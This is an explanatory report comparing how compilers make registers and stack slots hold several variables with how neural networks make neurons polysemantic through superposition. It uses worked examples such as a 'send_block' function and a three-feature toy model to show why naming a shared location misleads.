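# Shared Registers and Stack Slots Compared with Polysemantic Neurons as Obstacles to Naming

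## Registers, stack slots, neurons and the job of naming what they hold

Reverse engineering means finding out how something works without its makers' plans. Analysts of compiled programs do this by studying machine instructions without the source code, the text that programmers write, which companies and malware authors rarely publish. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do it with trained neural networks, which have no source code for their behaviour because a training process sets the numbers inside them. Both groups look at places that hold values and try to name what is there, such as a packet length, a loop counter or the presence of a car in a photograph. Both find that one place often holds several unrelated things, so any single name for it is wrong part of the time.

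Here, "location" means a register or stack slot in a compiled program, or a neuron in a neural network.

### What compilation discards

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The programmer works with source variables, which have names (`count`, `buffer`) and types. A type specifies the kind of value a variable holds, such as a whole number or a pointer (the address of something else in memory). The processor has no such names or types, only registers and memory. Registers are a small set of storage cells on the chip with fixed labels such as `eax`, and the instruction `add eax, 5` adds five to the number in `eax`. In memory, each running function keeps its working values in a region called its stack frame. A stack slot is a fixed position in that frame, such as `[rbp-4]`, which starts four bytes below the address in the register `rbp`.

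According to *Decompilation*, a lecture from a University of Cambridge course on optimising compilers, even a simple compiler drops comments, types, the names of functions and variables, and the original form of loops and conditionals. An optimising compiler, which rewrites the program to make it faster, also puts unrelated local variables into one register during register allocation. In the lecture's example, a program has a whole number `x`, equal to 42, and later a pointer `y` to a piece of text. After compilation, the register `r3` receives 42 and later the address 0xFF34, through instructions of the same form. Nothing in `r3` marks one value as a number and the other as an address, so the lecture describes giving each register a type as "a bit hopeless".

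Variable names disappear just as completely. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) shows two C loops that add up the numbers from 0 to 9, a `for` loop with a counter `i` and a `while` loop with a counter `n`. Both compile to the same instructions, with the counter in the slot at `rbp-4` and the running total at `rbp-8`, so no one can tell from the instructions alone which loop the programmer wrote.

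The compiler also discards the link between variable and location unless the programmer asks it to keep a record. With the option `-g`, common C compilers write out debug information, usually in the standard DWARF format. LLVM's *Allow Location Descriptions on the DWARF Expression Stack*, a proposal from an open-source compiler project, explains that DWARF maps a source variable to its location at a particular point in the program. In one of the proposal's examples, a small structure `x` sits in the register `rdi` over one range of instruction addresses and in a stack slot over the next. Other variables may lie partly in a register and partly in memory, or the optimiser may have removed them. We can therefore say where `x` is, or what `rdi` holds, only for a given instruction.

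Software mostly ships without this record. Stripping a binary, which is a file of compiled code, removes its symbols, meaning the names of functions and global data along with any debug information. The usual tool on Linux is `strip`. Its manual page, *strip(1)*, describes one option that removes all of this and another that removes only the debug information. It also describes how a developer can first save the debug information in a separate file, so that the shipped copy is smaller and the developer can still trace faults in it. Names of local variables are lost more easily than names of functions, because a compiler run without `-g` never puts them in the file.

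### What a decompiler prints instead

A decompiler translates machine instructions back into C-like code, in which it has to declare variables. Without debug information it has no names for them, so it generates numbered names that don't describe what the variables are for. *STRIDE* (2024), which presents a system for recovering variable names and types, gives `v1`, `v2` and `a3` as typical examples. This report calls these variables decompiler variables to distinguish them from the source variables, which they may or may not match.

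A few variables get better names by rule. If a variable is passed to a well-known library function, the decompiler may borrow a name from that function's description. In an example from *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023), this produces `n`, a reasonable name for a length, for a variable that the programmer used to hold the length of an IP packet header. Another variable in the same function gets only the placeholder `v29`.

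Decompilers also infer types, sometimes incorrectly. A tutorial from Hex-Rays, which makes a widely used commercial decompiler of the same name, shows a short function in which the decompiler declares `v2` as an integer because the code first uses it in a subtraction. `v2` is actually a pointer to bytes, and the subtraction moves it back by one byte. A person has to notice this and correct the type. The tutorial also recommends renaming variables as the simplest way to make the output readable, such as changing `v3` to `counter` once the analyst knows what it counts.

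Pal, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Len or index or count, anything but v1*, describe naming variables one by one as tedious, and built a language model named VARBERT to do part of the work. In their study with human readers, the model's names made decompiled code easier and faster to understand. How often such models recover the programmer's own name depends heavily on the test. Lacomis and colleagues reported up to 74.3% for their system, DIRE. Pal and colleagues cite the published evaluation of another system, DIRTY, on whose data set DIRE found the original name 57.5% of the time, but only 31.8% of the time on functions that were not also in the training data. VARBERT reached about 54% on optimised programs in Pal and colleagues' own, larger collection. These figures measure only the choice of name, because the decompiler has already settled which writes and reads belong to each variable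 before the models name it. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, a survey of 66 studies, likewise treat recovering variable names as a separate task from recovering types and functions.

An example shows how much depends on that earlier decision. Hex-Rays' *Introduction to Decompilation vs. Disassembly* prints a function of three dozen instructions beside its decompiled form. The function finds the Windows directory and computes the length of a path inside it. Each variable in the decompiled text has a comment giving its location, which is a register for a register variable and a position in the frame for a stack variable, according to Hex-Rays' *Igor's tip of the week #66*. Four of the variables have the same register, `eax`, in their comments.

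| Variable in `eax` | What writes it | Last use |
|---|---|---|
| `func`, the address of a system function | a load from memory, or the return from a lookup | the call to that address |
| `h`, a handle to a system library | a library call that returns it | the next instruction, which passes it to the lookup |
| `dirlen`, the length of a directory name | either of two calls that return it | a length check, or the addition of 5 that follows |
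| `outlen`, the function's result | that addition, or a call that measures a string | the function's return |

Each row is a live range, the stretch of a program from where a value is written to its last use, including all the writes and uses that belong together. The live range of `h` is short, because the library call leaves the handle in `eax` and the next instruction passes it on. The live range of `func` has two writes. On one path the program finds the address already in memory; on the other it looks the address up, putting `h` into `eax` and then overwriting it. Both paths lead to the same test and the same call, so both writes belong to one variable, even though `h` occupies the register in between.

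The label "`eax` = function pointer" would be right for some lines of this listing and wrong for the rest. Hex-Rays notes that selecting `eax` in the raw instructions highlights many occurrences that have nothing to do with the pointer, while selecting the variable in the decompiled text highlights only the right ones. It adds that people very rarely rename registers in a disassembler, the tool that lists the raw instructions, because renaming a register hides how the code uses it. It is therefore more useful to name the live range than the register.

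### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 1 gets a sum of 5. The weights and some other numbers, all fixed once training ends, are the network's parameters. The neuron's output is called its activation and varies with the input, so it might be 0 on one photograph and 6.3 on the next.

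A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. A layer of a thousand neurons produces a thousand numbers, which make up one point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a set of proportions, such as a lot of neuron 12, a little of neuron 40 and less of neuron 77. A direction can also involve just one neuron, as with the individual neurons that detect cars in the image network InceptionV1.

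Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. For example, one neuron may activate strongly on photographs of both cars and cats. Researchers have found such neurons in artificial networks and in brains, according to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

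A feature is much less well defined than a source variable, and Sharkey and colleagues write that satisfactory formal definitions remain elusive. A programmer declared the variable, so there is a fact about what it was. Lacomis and colleagues built an answer key by compiling programs with debug information, decompiling them with and without it, and pairing up the variables. Trained language models have no equivalent debug information that names their features.

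### Olah's comparison

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Chris Olah compares reverse engineering a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. The network's parameters correspond to the compiled binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the program's memory, and its neurons or feature directions to variables or memory locations.

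Olah starts from a statement like `y = x + 5`, which means nothing to a reader who does not know what `x` and `y` are. A network parameter likewise describes how one activation affects another, so it makes sense only once both activations do. Memory is too large to understand all at once, since the number of states it can be in grows exponentially with its size, but programmers can treat it as separate variables and think about them one at a time. Olah argues that a reverse engineer therefore has to segment the memory into variables and then find out what each one means. Networks need the same treatment, and Olah suggests that finding interpretable neurons is arguably the central task of the field.

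Olah also gives a reason to hope that the segmenting will often be easy. Most bytes in a computer's memory hold one thing, partly because processors have instructions that work on whole bytes, which makes it convenient to group information that way. Activation functions may have a similar effect, since they act on each neuron separately and so favour features that line up with single neurons. He acknowledges that many neurons do not line up with single features, and gives polysemantic neurons as an example.

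Olah calls the piece an informal note on some intuitions, and it reports no experiment, so it is best read as a proposal about what to look for. One row of its comparison groups "variable" with "memory location" on the program side and "neuron" with "feature direction" on the network side, but the terms in each group refer to different things when storage is shared. For example, `eax` is one location that holds four variables, and the neuron for cars and cats is one neuron that represents two features. Location therefore corresponds to neuron, and variable to feature. Olah also describes memory as a set of positions that each have a meaning, whereas the meaning of `eax` also depends on the point in the program.

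### The order of the work

Sharkey and colleagues describe a three-step procedure that they say applies to engines and software as much as to networks. The researcher breaks the object into simpler parts (decomposition), forms hypotheses about what each part does (description), and tests those hypotheses (validation), for instance by checking whether a description of a component predicts its activation on untried inputs. If a hypothesis fails, the researcher improves the description or the decomposition.

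There is a practical reason for this order. Researchers often describe a component by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. The review warns that this often yields a plausible description even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that the component was the right one to label, and the review criticizes researchers in the field for commonly presenting hypotheses as conclusions. Some researchers instead start from a concept and search the network for whatever corresponds to it, but this only finds concepts somebody thought to look for.

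To decompose a single location, the analyst first checks whether it is shared. For a register, this means checking whether it holds values from separate live ranges, and for a neuron, it means looking at the whole range of inputs that activate it. If the location is shared, the analyst then splits it. The standard tool for splitting registers and stack slots is SSA form, which rewrites the program so that every write creates a new, numbered version of the location. For neurons, it is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

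The next step is to decide how far to split, because both tools can split too finely. Pal and colleagues point out that a decompiler may declare many variables where the source had one, for instance when the compiler has made temporary copies. VARBERT tries to predict which of the decompiler's variables the programmer never wrote. Naming comes last, once each piece holds one thing, and the name is still a hypothesis that further inspection of the code or network can overturn.

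## How one location comes to hold several things

### Giving out registers

Processors have few registers, usually between 8 and 32 according to Hack's 2007 Karlsruhe doctoral thesis, *Register Allocation for Programs in SSA Form*. A function can easily have more variables than that. Memory has room for all of them but is much slower to access, so compilers try to keep as many variables as possible in registers. One register can hold several variables at different times because each variable needs it only during its live range. After a variable's last use, the register is free for something else.

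The best-known way to assign variables to registers is graph colouring. The compiler first works out which variables are live at each point of the program, meaning that a later instruction may still need their current values. It then draws a graph with a dot for each live range and a line between any two that overlap. (Compiler texts call this overlap "interference", which means something else in work on neural networks.) Finally, it colours the dots, using one colour for each of the K registers, so that no line connects two dots of the same colour. Two dots with no line between them can have the same colour, in which case their variables share a register.

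If K colours are too few, the compiler spills a live range by keeping the value in a stack slot and adding a store after each write and a load before each use. It then removes the dot and tries again. *Improving the Graph Coloring Register Allocator*, a blog post by a programmer who worked on the Haskell compiler GHC, explains these steps plainly.

Take an invented function that scrambles a 64-byte block of data and transmits it:

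```
 1  int send_block(char *buf, int len) {
 2      if (len > 64)
 3          len = 64;
 4      pad_to_64(buf, len);
 5      int i = 0;
 6      do {
 7          buf[i] = buf[i] ^ 0x5A;
 8          i = i + 1;
 9      } while (i < 64);
10      int err = transmit(buf);
11      log_result(err);
12      return finish(buf, err); }
```

The caller supplies `buf` and `len`, so both are live from line 1. Suppose the processor has only two registers, `r1` and `r2`. To keep the example small, suppose also that a call changes only the register that receives its result.

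| Variable | What it holds | Live on lines | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| `buf` | the address of the data | 1–12 | `r1` |
| `len` | how many bytes the caller supplied | 1–4 | `r2` |
| `i` | the current position in the block | 5–9 | `r2` |
| `err` | the error code from the transmission | 10–12 | `r2` |

The graph has four dots and three lines, which run from `buf` to each of the other variables. No lines connect `len`, `i` and `err`, because the program finishes using each one before it starts using the next. Two colours are enough, so no variable has to be kept in memory. In the machine code, a byte count, a position and an error code all appear as `r2`.

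This grouping depends only on where the program uses the variables, not on what they mean. If line 9 read `while (i < len)`, `len` would be live up to line 9 and would overlap `i`. Inside the loop, the program would need `buf`, `len` and `i` at once, and two registers could not hold them. A compiler for x86, the processor family of most desktop computers, would do well to spill `len`, because x86 instructions can compare a register directly with a value in memory. `r2` would then hold only `i` and `err`, and `len` would have a stack slot.

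Real functions produce much larger graphs, and no known method finds the best colouring of every large graph quickly. Hack recounts a 1981 proof by Chaitin and colleagues that any graph can arise from some program, so compilers cannot count on getting only easy ones. They colour by rules of thumb, and two compilers, or two versions of one compiler, can group the same variables differently. Hack himself shows that programs in SSA form produce only graphs of a special kind that is easy to colour. Such a program needs as many registers as the largest number of variables live at any one instruction, which is two in `send_block`.

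Some compilers, including GHC by default, assign registers by linear scan instead of graph colouring. Linear scan runs faster but generally produces somewhat slower code. Under both methods, two live ranges can share a register only if they never overlap.

Compilers also make variables share a register to avoid copying, even when registers are not scarce. When a program copies one variable into another and never needs the two separately afterwards, the compiler can put both in the same register and delete the copy instruction, a step called coalescing. An analyst then has no instruction that marks where the first variable ends and the second begins.

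The blog post describes a more accidental case. Before a compiler assigns real registers, it writes its instructions with as many made-up register names as it needs. In the post's example from GHC's output, the code repeatedly wrote and then read one such name, without carrying any value from one round to the next. These were separate live ranges, but because they shared a name, the allocator had to put them in one physical register, even if others were free.

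### Stack slots

Compilers reuse stack slots for a similar reason, to keep the stack frame small. In C, a variable declared inside a pair of braces exists only until the closing brace, so two variables of the same size in separate blocks can share one slot. The C compiler GCC has an option, `-fstack-reuse`, that controls this, and LLVM has a step called stack colouring that merges slots whose variables are never live at the same time.

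This reuse is safe if the program follows the language's rules. Some C programs break them by keeping a variable's address after its block has ended. Such a program may then read another variable's value from that address, and turning off the reuse often hides the fault.

Noonan, Loginov and Cok (2016), in *Polymorphic Type Inference for Machine Code*, describe how slot reuse affects reverse engineering. Before building Retypd, a tool that infers types from machine instructions, they collected the patterns in compiled code that mislead such tools. One example is the C function `close_last`, which receives the address of the first record in a linked list, where each record holds the address of the next. The function follows the list to the last record, takes a file number from it and closes that file.

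When the function starts, the stack slot for its argument holds the address of a record. At the end, the compiled code writes the file number, a small integer that identifies a file, into the same 32-bit slot and jumps to the library function `close`, which expects its own argument there. The two values are unrelated. Noonan and colleagues conclude that a tool cannot assume that each variable has its own location, or even that variables that share a location at different times have the same type.

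### Two values at the same moment

In all of these cases, the variables use the location at different times. Two small values can also occupy different parts of one register at the same time. On x86 processors, the lowest byte of `eax` is named `al`, and the next byte up is `ah`. A program can put 3 in `al` and 5 in `ah`, and change either without affecting the other. An instruction that reads both bytes together, under the name `ax`, gets 5 × 256 + 3, or 1283, which has no meaning in the program. *Static Single Assignment for Decompilation* (Van Emmerik, 2007) devotes a section to overlapped registers as one of the problems of tracing data through machine code.

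Programmers also pack several values into one location, and Noonan and colleagues list some of the ways they do it. One is to store a small marker in the bits of an address that would otherwise always be zero. Another is used in linked lists that a program can walk in both directions. Each record in such a list normally holds the addresses of the next and previous records, but some programs save space by storing only the exclusive or (XOR) of the two addresses. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ, and applying it again with one of the numbers gives back the other. A program walking forwards knows the address of the record it just left, so it can work out the next address from the stored number.

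In a third kind of sharing, a single value serves two variables at once. Noonan and colleagues give the example of a call that passes zero to a function for both a whole number and an address. In C, a zero passed as an address is the null pointer, which points at nothing. A compiler typically sets `eax` to zero once and pushes it onto the stack twice, so `eax` briefly holds both the number and the address. Compilers do this because pushing a register takes one byte of code, while pushing a written-out zero takes five.

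Their other example is a function, `get_T`, that calls `get_S` to get the address of one kind of object and then `S2T` to convert it into the address of another kind. If `get_S` returns null, `get_T` must return null too. Since `eax` already contains that null, the compiled code jumps straight to the exit. When `get_T` returns, `eax` therefore holds either the result of `S2T` or the null from `get_S`. A tool that doesn't account for this will treat two unrelated types of address as the same.

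### Superposition

Neural networks also run short of space, in their case directions at right angles. If two features have directions at right angles, a network can read one without interference from the other. A layer with a thousand neurons has room for at most a thousand directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a language model may have a use for far more features than that.

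In the influential paper *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic and Harvard propose that networks store features along directions that are only nearly at right angles, because there are many more of these than exactly perpendicular ones. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is on, the others look slightly on as well. They argue that networks can tolerate this because most features are sparse, meaning that they are off on most inputs. For instance, a feature for a particular person's name matters in very few sentences.

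The smallest interesting case has three features and two hidden units. Give each feature a direction one unit long, at 120 degrees to the other two:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

When feature A is on at strength 1, the two hidden units take the values 1 and 0. When several features are on, their directions add up. The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each hidden unit by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the products. With only A on, the reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The network then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

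| Features on | Hidden units | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is on, the result is exact even though the layer has fewer units than features, because the interference is always negative and the ReLU removes it. When two features are on at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead. If their strengths are unequal, the weaker one can be lost. With A on at 1 and B at 0.4, A reads 0.8 and B reads −0.1, which the ReLU sets to 0.

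With all three features on at equal strength, the directions cancel and both hidden units are zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that no method of reading the hidden units can distinguish this input from one with no features on. When only A and B are on, each at strength 1, the hidden values are 0.5 and 0.87. The simple reading does not recover the two features from these values, but someone who knows the three directions and that at most two features are on can identify both features and their strengths. For this reason Shi and colleagues organise the whole theory by the kind of decoder, the procedure that turns activations back into features.

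How much these errors matter depends on how often they occur. Suppose each feature is on in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then on together in about 0.03% of inputs (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). If the network instead gave A and B a hidden unit each and ignored C, it would be wrong on 1% of inputs, more than thirty times as often. If each feature were on half the time, two or more would be on together in half of all inputs, and this arrangement would work poorly.

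Shi and colleagues work out when sharing reduces error in an even smaller case, two features in a single hidden unit. One feature pushes the unit up, the other pushes it down, and a ReLU reads each side. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and the unit stays at zero. If each feature is on with probability p, the expected error is 2p², compared with p for a unit that keeps only one feature, so sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. The ReLU is essential because the best linear reading of this unit explains only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are.

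### What the toy models did

The directions in the 120-degree example were chosen by hand, so it shows only that such an arrangement would work. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces a similar one on its own. They generated artificial inputs in which each number stood for one feature and was either zero, with a fixed probability, or a random value between 0 and 1. They then trained a small network to compress these numbers into fewer hidden units and reconstruct them, weighting each feature's error by its assigned importance.

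Without a ReLU at the output, the network always kept the most important features, one for each hidden unit, and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as features were on most of the time. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in superposition, starting with the less important. With two hidden units, it arranged five equally important features, each on 5% of the time, in a regular pentagon. According to the study, the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features is the equilateral triangle in the example above.

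The network therefore either ignored a feature, gave it its own dimension, or stored it in superposition, and the switch between these outcomes seemed abrupt. The study measures the share of a dimension each feature gets in superposition. In the triangle that share is two thirds, so three features use exactly two dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same limit in terms of capacity. Because the number of dimensions is limited, any capacity one feature gains must come from others.

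How the toy networks arranged features also depended on which ones tended to appear together. The networks put features that always appeared together at right angles if they could. Features that never appeared together tended to share a dimension, in opposite directions where possible, so that the interference was negative.

These experiments show that superposition can arise through ordinary training, but it is harder to say how common it is in large networks. Elhage and colleagues knew the features in advance because they had made them up, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model. They write that it is very unclear what to generalise to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives a reason to expect a mixture. Rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones, or ones where an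 error would be dangerous, may need cleaner directions.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic. In the triangle, the first hidden unit goes up for A and down for B and C, and the second goes up for B and down for C. A researcher can observe that a neuron is polysemantic by looking at the inputs that change its activation, but superposition is only one of several explanations for it.

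The simplest way a neuron comes to respond to several features is that the features do not line up with the neurons. For example, two features can be represented in two neurons along directions that are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. No information is lost, since rotating the axes back separates the features exactly. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition should be defined by the angles between features, which a rotation does not change.

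Whether there is reason to expect features to line up with individual neurons depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues call a layer's axes "privileged" where something in the design singles them out, such as the activation functions in Olah's argument, though even there features need not match neurons. In word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language models represent words, nothing singles out the axes, so there is no reason to expect any one number to have a meaning. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that units in such a layer can mix features even when there are as many units as features.

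Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of the toy network gave it privileged axes, and many neurons then lined up with single features. A network with ten features and five neurons could contain both neurons that represented one feature and neurons that represented several. Neurons with several features became more common as the features became sparser.

Chance can also make a neuron polysemantic, as Lecomte and colleagues describe in *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, and *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper. A network starts training with random weights, so each feature begins with a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the rest. In their toy network, which was trained with a penalty on the total size of the activations, connections above a certain size grow and smaller ones shrink until one neuron represents the whole feature. Two unrelated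 features that start with their strongest connections to the same neuron may both end up represented by it.

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, any given pair of features has a one in 1,000 chance of starting on the same neuron. There are 4,950 pairs, so about five will collide. A collision lasts only if the two features push the neuron in opposite directions, because the output ReLU can then tell them apart and training has no error to correct. This happens about half the time, so two or three neurons end up with two features each, even though about 900 neurons represent no feature. Collisions become rare only once the number of neurons reaches roughly the square of the number of features, here 10,000. The report's experiments matched the predicted number of polysemantic neurons fairly well.

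The setup favours this result, however, because every training input contained exactly one feature, so a shared neuron never caused an error. One reader commented that the effect would probably shrink greatly, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes appeared together. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely appear together, but that this needed testing. The report also acknowledges that the activation penalty driving the process is uncommon in modern networks. The result shows that polysemantic neurons can form without a shortage of space, but how many in real networks form this way remains open. GHC's reused register name is a similar case in compilers, since that sharing also came from how the process started and continued after it was no longer needed.

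Lecomte's colliding features also show that researchers do not quite agree on what "superposition" covers. Elhage and colleagues use it for a layer with more features than dimensions, which rules these features out. Shi and colleagues require that the features in a group are not all at right angles to one another and that a single decoder can recover each of them to a stated accuracy. Two features that point in opposite directions along one neuron meet both conditions, however many idle neurons surround them.

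A neuron may sometimes look polysemantic only because the researcher has listed the wrong features. For example, a network can multiply two numbers x and y using their sum and difference, because xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4. A neuron that tracks x + y will respond to a large x and also to a large y, so it looks polysemantic to a researcher who expects the features to be x and y, but monosemantic to one who treats the sum as a feature. Words with several meanings raise a related problem. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that such words affect measurements of superposition in language models. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" will be active in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers, which need not mean that the network has combined two concepts in it.

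### Never together and seldom together

Compilers and networks both save space by storing together things that are not needed at the same time, but compilers apply this condition more strictly. A compiler lets `len` and `i` share `r2` only if no path through the function could need both at once. If a branch taken once in a million runs needed both, their live ranges would overlap and the compiler would have to keep them apart. Training has no such rule because it reduces the average error over many examples. If two features coincide in only three inputs out of ten thousand, letting them share a neuron adds very little to that average.

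This difference also matters when space runs out. A compiler can spill values to memory, which is slower but keeps every value exact. A network layer has no slower storage, so it must leave a feature out or let it interfere with others, and either way it gets some inputs wrong. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe interference in the weights between features as well as in the activations, and consider this weight interference a central obstacle to explaining a network's behaviour beyond single examples.

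Programs and networks are more alike in how much space they need. By Hack's result, a program in SSA form needs only as many registers as the largest number of variables live at any one instruction, however many it has in total. For networks, Shi and colleagues report that if at most k of d features are on at once, a layer with width proportional to k × log(d/k) can be enough to recover them. Because d matters only through the logarithm, it can grow greatly with little increase in width. Recovery at this width requires suitable directions and a decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activations. A single linear reading that works for every combination needs a width that grows nearly with the square of k. Trained networks use simpler readings than such a search, so the smaller width is possible in principle but a poor guide to what a given layer does.

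In the toy experiments, the features that never appear together correspond most closely to variables with separate live ranges. The ReLU can remove all the interference between these features, and sharing does no harm in either system. Most pairs of features in a real network probably appear together some of the time, which has no counterpart in register allocation.

The larger difference for naming is how to tell apart the things that share a location. Variables that share a register mostly use it at different times. On line 7 of `send_block`, `r2` holds `i` on every run, whatever the data. An analyst who knows the position in the program knows which variable the register holds, without checking any other register.

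Features share neurons across inputs. Each time the network runs, a layer computes all its activations in one step. Every feature's direction is available in that step, and the input determines which are in use, so a line number cannot identify the feature a neuron currently stands for. In the triangle, a value of −0.5 in the first hidden unit could come from B or from C. The second unit distinguishes them, with 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Identifying the feature therefore requires the pattern of activations across the layer.

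Some programs come closer to this situation. When `get_T` returns, `eax` holds the result of one call on some runs and of another call on others, so the analyst has to know which path the run took as well as the position in the program. The XOR-linked list is closer still. Its stored number combines two addresses, and neither can be read from it without further information. But given one address, the program can always recover the other exactly.

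## Signs of a shared register or stack slot, and the wrong names that follow when they are missed

The live ranges in `send_block` were easy to list because its source code was available. An analyst with only the machine code has to work out from the uses of `r2` whether it holds one variable or several. Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest.

### Evidence that a location is shared

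The best evidence that a location is shared is that its uses need incompatible types. In an example from Van Emmerik, a program writes 5 to a stack slot and prints it as an integer. It then writes a function's address to the same slot and calls the function, and finally writes the letter "a" there and prints it as a character. A C variable has only one type, so a decompiler has to declare separate variables here or use a `union`, which lets values of different types occupy the same memory. A `union` in decompiled code can therefore explicitly mark a shared location.

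The same example shows how sharing can confuse an analyst who does look at types. The program copies the slot's address into the register `edi` while the slot still holds the number, but uses that address only to read the letter stored there later. An analyst who goes by the line where the copy happens would wrongly describe `edi` as the address of the number.

Type changes can also wrongly suggest that several variables share a register or stack slot. *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) compares decompiled functions with their source code, including one that fills in a structure. The decompiler declares the structure's address, `a1`, as an integer, then converts, or casts, it to the address of an eight-byte value on three lines and of a four-byte value on a fourth. `a1` holds one address throughout, and the casts differ only because the structure's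 fields have different sizes, but they look like evidence of several variables. Programmers also write casts themselves, which is why Van Emmerik warns against relying on types alone to separate variables.

In `send_block`, `len`, `i` and `err` are all whole numbers, so types don't help and the analyst has to look at the writes. A write that doesn't use the location's old value, such as `i = 0` on line 5, may start a new variable, whereas `i = i + 1` uses the old value and so continues the same one. But `len = 64` on line 3 doesn't use the old value either, yet it belongs to the same variable as the number the caller supplied.

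Lines 3 and 5 differ in which values can reach the later reads. The call on line 4 receives either the caller's number or 64, depending on the path, so both belong to one live range. After line 5, no instruction can read an earlier value from `r2`, so the data flow breaks there. In SSA form, the break appears as versions of the location that no phi-function connects. A phi-function joins versions where two paths meet. The data flow breaks again at line 10, where the result of `transmit` replaces the position.

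A break proves that two live ranges are separate, but the programmer may still have used one variable for both. Van Emmerik's example is an array index reused in a second loop. Declaring two indexes could produce the same machine code, and when the types agree, there is no general way to tell which the programmer did. This uncertainty does little harm to naming, since "index" is a good name for both live ranges.

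The weakest evidence that a register or stack slot is shared is a name that fits one part of a function and not another, because the analyst may have guessed the name wrong. It is also the easiest to notice, since it requires no tracing of values. For example, an analyst who has called `r2` a length should be suspicious on seeing it go up by one in a loop.

### What the decompiler shows

Decompilers do much of this tracing before the analyst sees any code, and the result shows mainly in the declarations. If the decompiler has separated the live ranges, it declares several variables, and in Hex-Rays output their comments all list the same register, as with the four variables in `eax`. If it has kept them together, it declares one variable, and nothing marks where the meaning changes unless the types conflict.

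Hex-Rays prints `LOBYTE(...)` for an operation on only the lowest byte of a variable, but this doesn't always mean that two small values share the register. In an example from Dramko and colleagues, the source line sets one bit of a variable called `sreg`, and no second value is involved. Hex-Rays prints two lines for it. The first writes to the low byte of a variable called `result`, and the second copies `result` into `sreg`. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, prints `sreg = sreg | 0x80`.

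Whether a decompiler separates live ranges of the same type depends partly on its policy. According to Van Emmerik, the simplest policy is to keep one output variable for each register or stack slot, and to create more only when types conflict or two versions are needed at once. This preserves useful information, since the compiler may well have given one variable one register. Merging variables as far as possible would shorten the output, but could put unrelated variables under one name.

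He also shows how the simple policy can lead to a wrong name. The main example in his thesis calculates the number of ways to choose r things from n. The register `edx` holds three of the programmer's integer variables, `n`, `num` and `i`. Inside the loop, `edx` is `num`, a factor that goes down by one each time. After the loop, the decompiled code has the line `edx = (int)st`, which stores the final answer in the same variable. If an analyst has renamed `edx` to `num`, the answer now has the name of one of the factors.

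### How the wrong name misleads

Van Emmerik stated the general problem in 2007: a name that is right for one live range can be wrong for the others. He considered this a place where an expert might usefully overrule the decompiler's default. Here is `send_block` if the decompiler keeps `r2` as one variable and the analyst names it after its first use:

```
int send_block(char *buf, int len) {
    if (len > 64)
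        len = 64;
    pad_to_64(buf, len);
    len = 0;
    do {
        buf[len] = buf[len] ^ 0x5A;
        len = len + 1;
    } while (len < 64);
    len = transmit(buf);
    log_result(len);
    return finish(buf, len); }
```

This version does exactly what the original does, so compiling and running it would not reveal the mistake, which only misleads readers.

The loop now appears to increment a length. It only steps through a block of fixed size, but a reader could think it produces data and counts the bytes. The last three lines are more misleading because they look so natural. `transmit` returns an error code, which `send_block` logs and passes to `finish`. But functions that transmit data often return the number of bytes sent, as `send` does in the standard networking library, so `len = transmit(buf)` seems to confirm the name. `finish(buf, len)` looks like one of the most common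 patterns in C, a function that takes data and its length. If the code for success is 0, a reader will mistake a successful transmission for one that sent nothing.

The mistake can also spread to `finish`, where the analyst names the second parameter as a length because it already seems to be one. That parameter may have its own register within `finish`, in which case no sign of sharing would reveal the error, and the analyst would have to go back to `send_block` to find its source.

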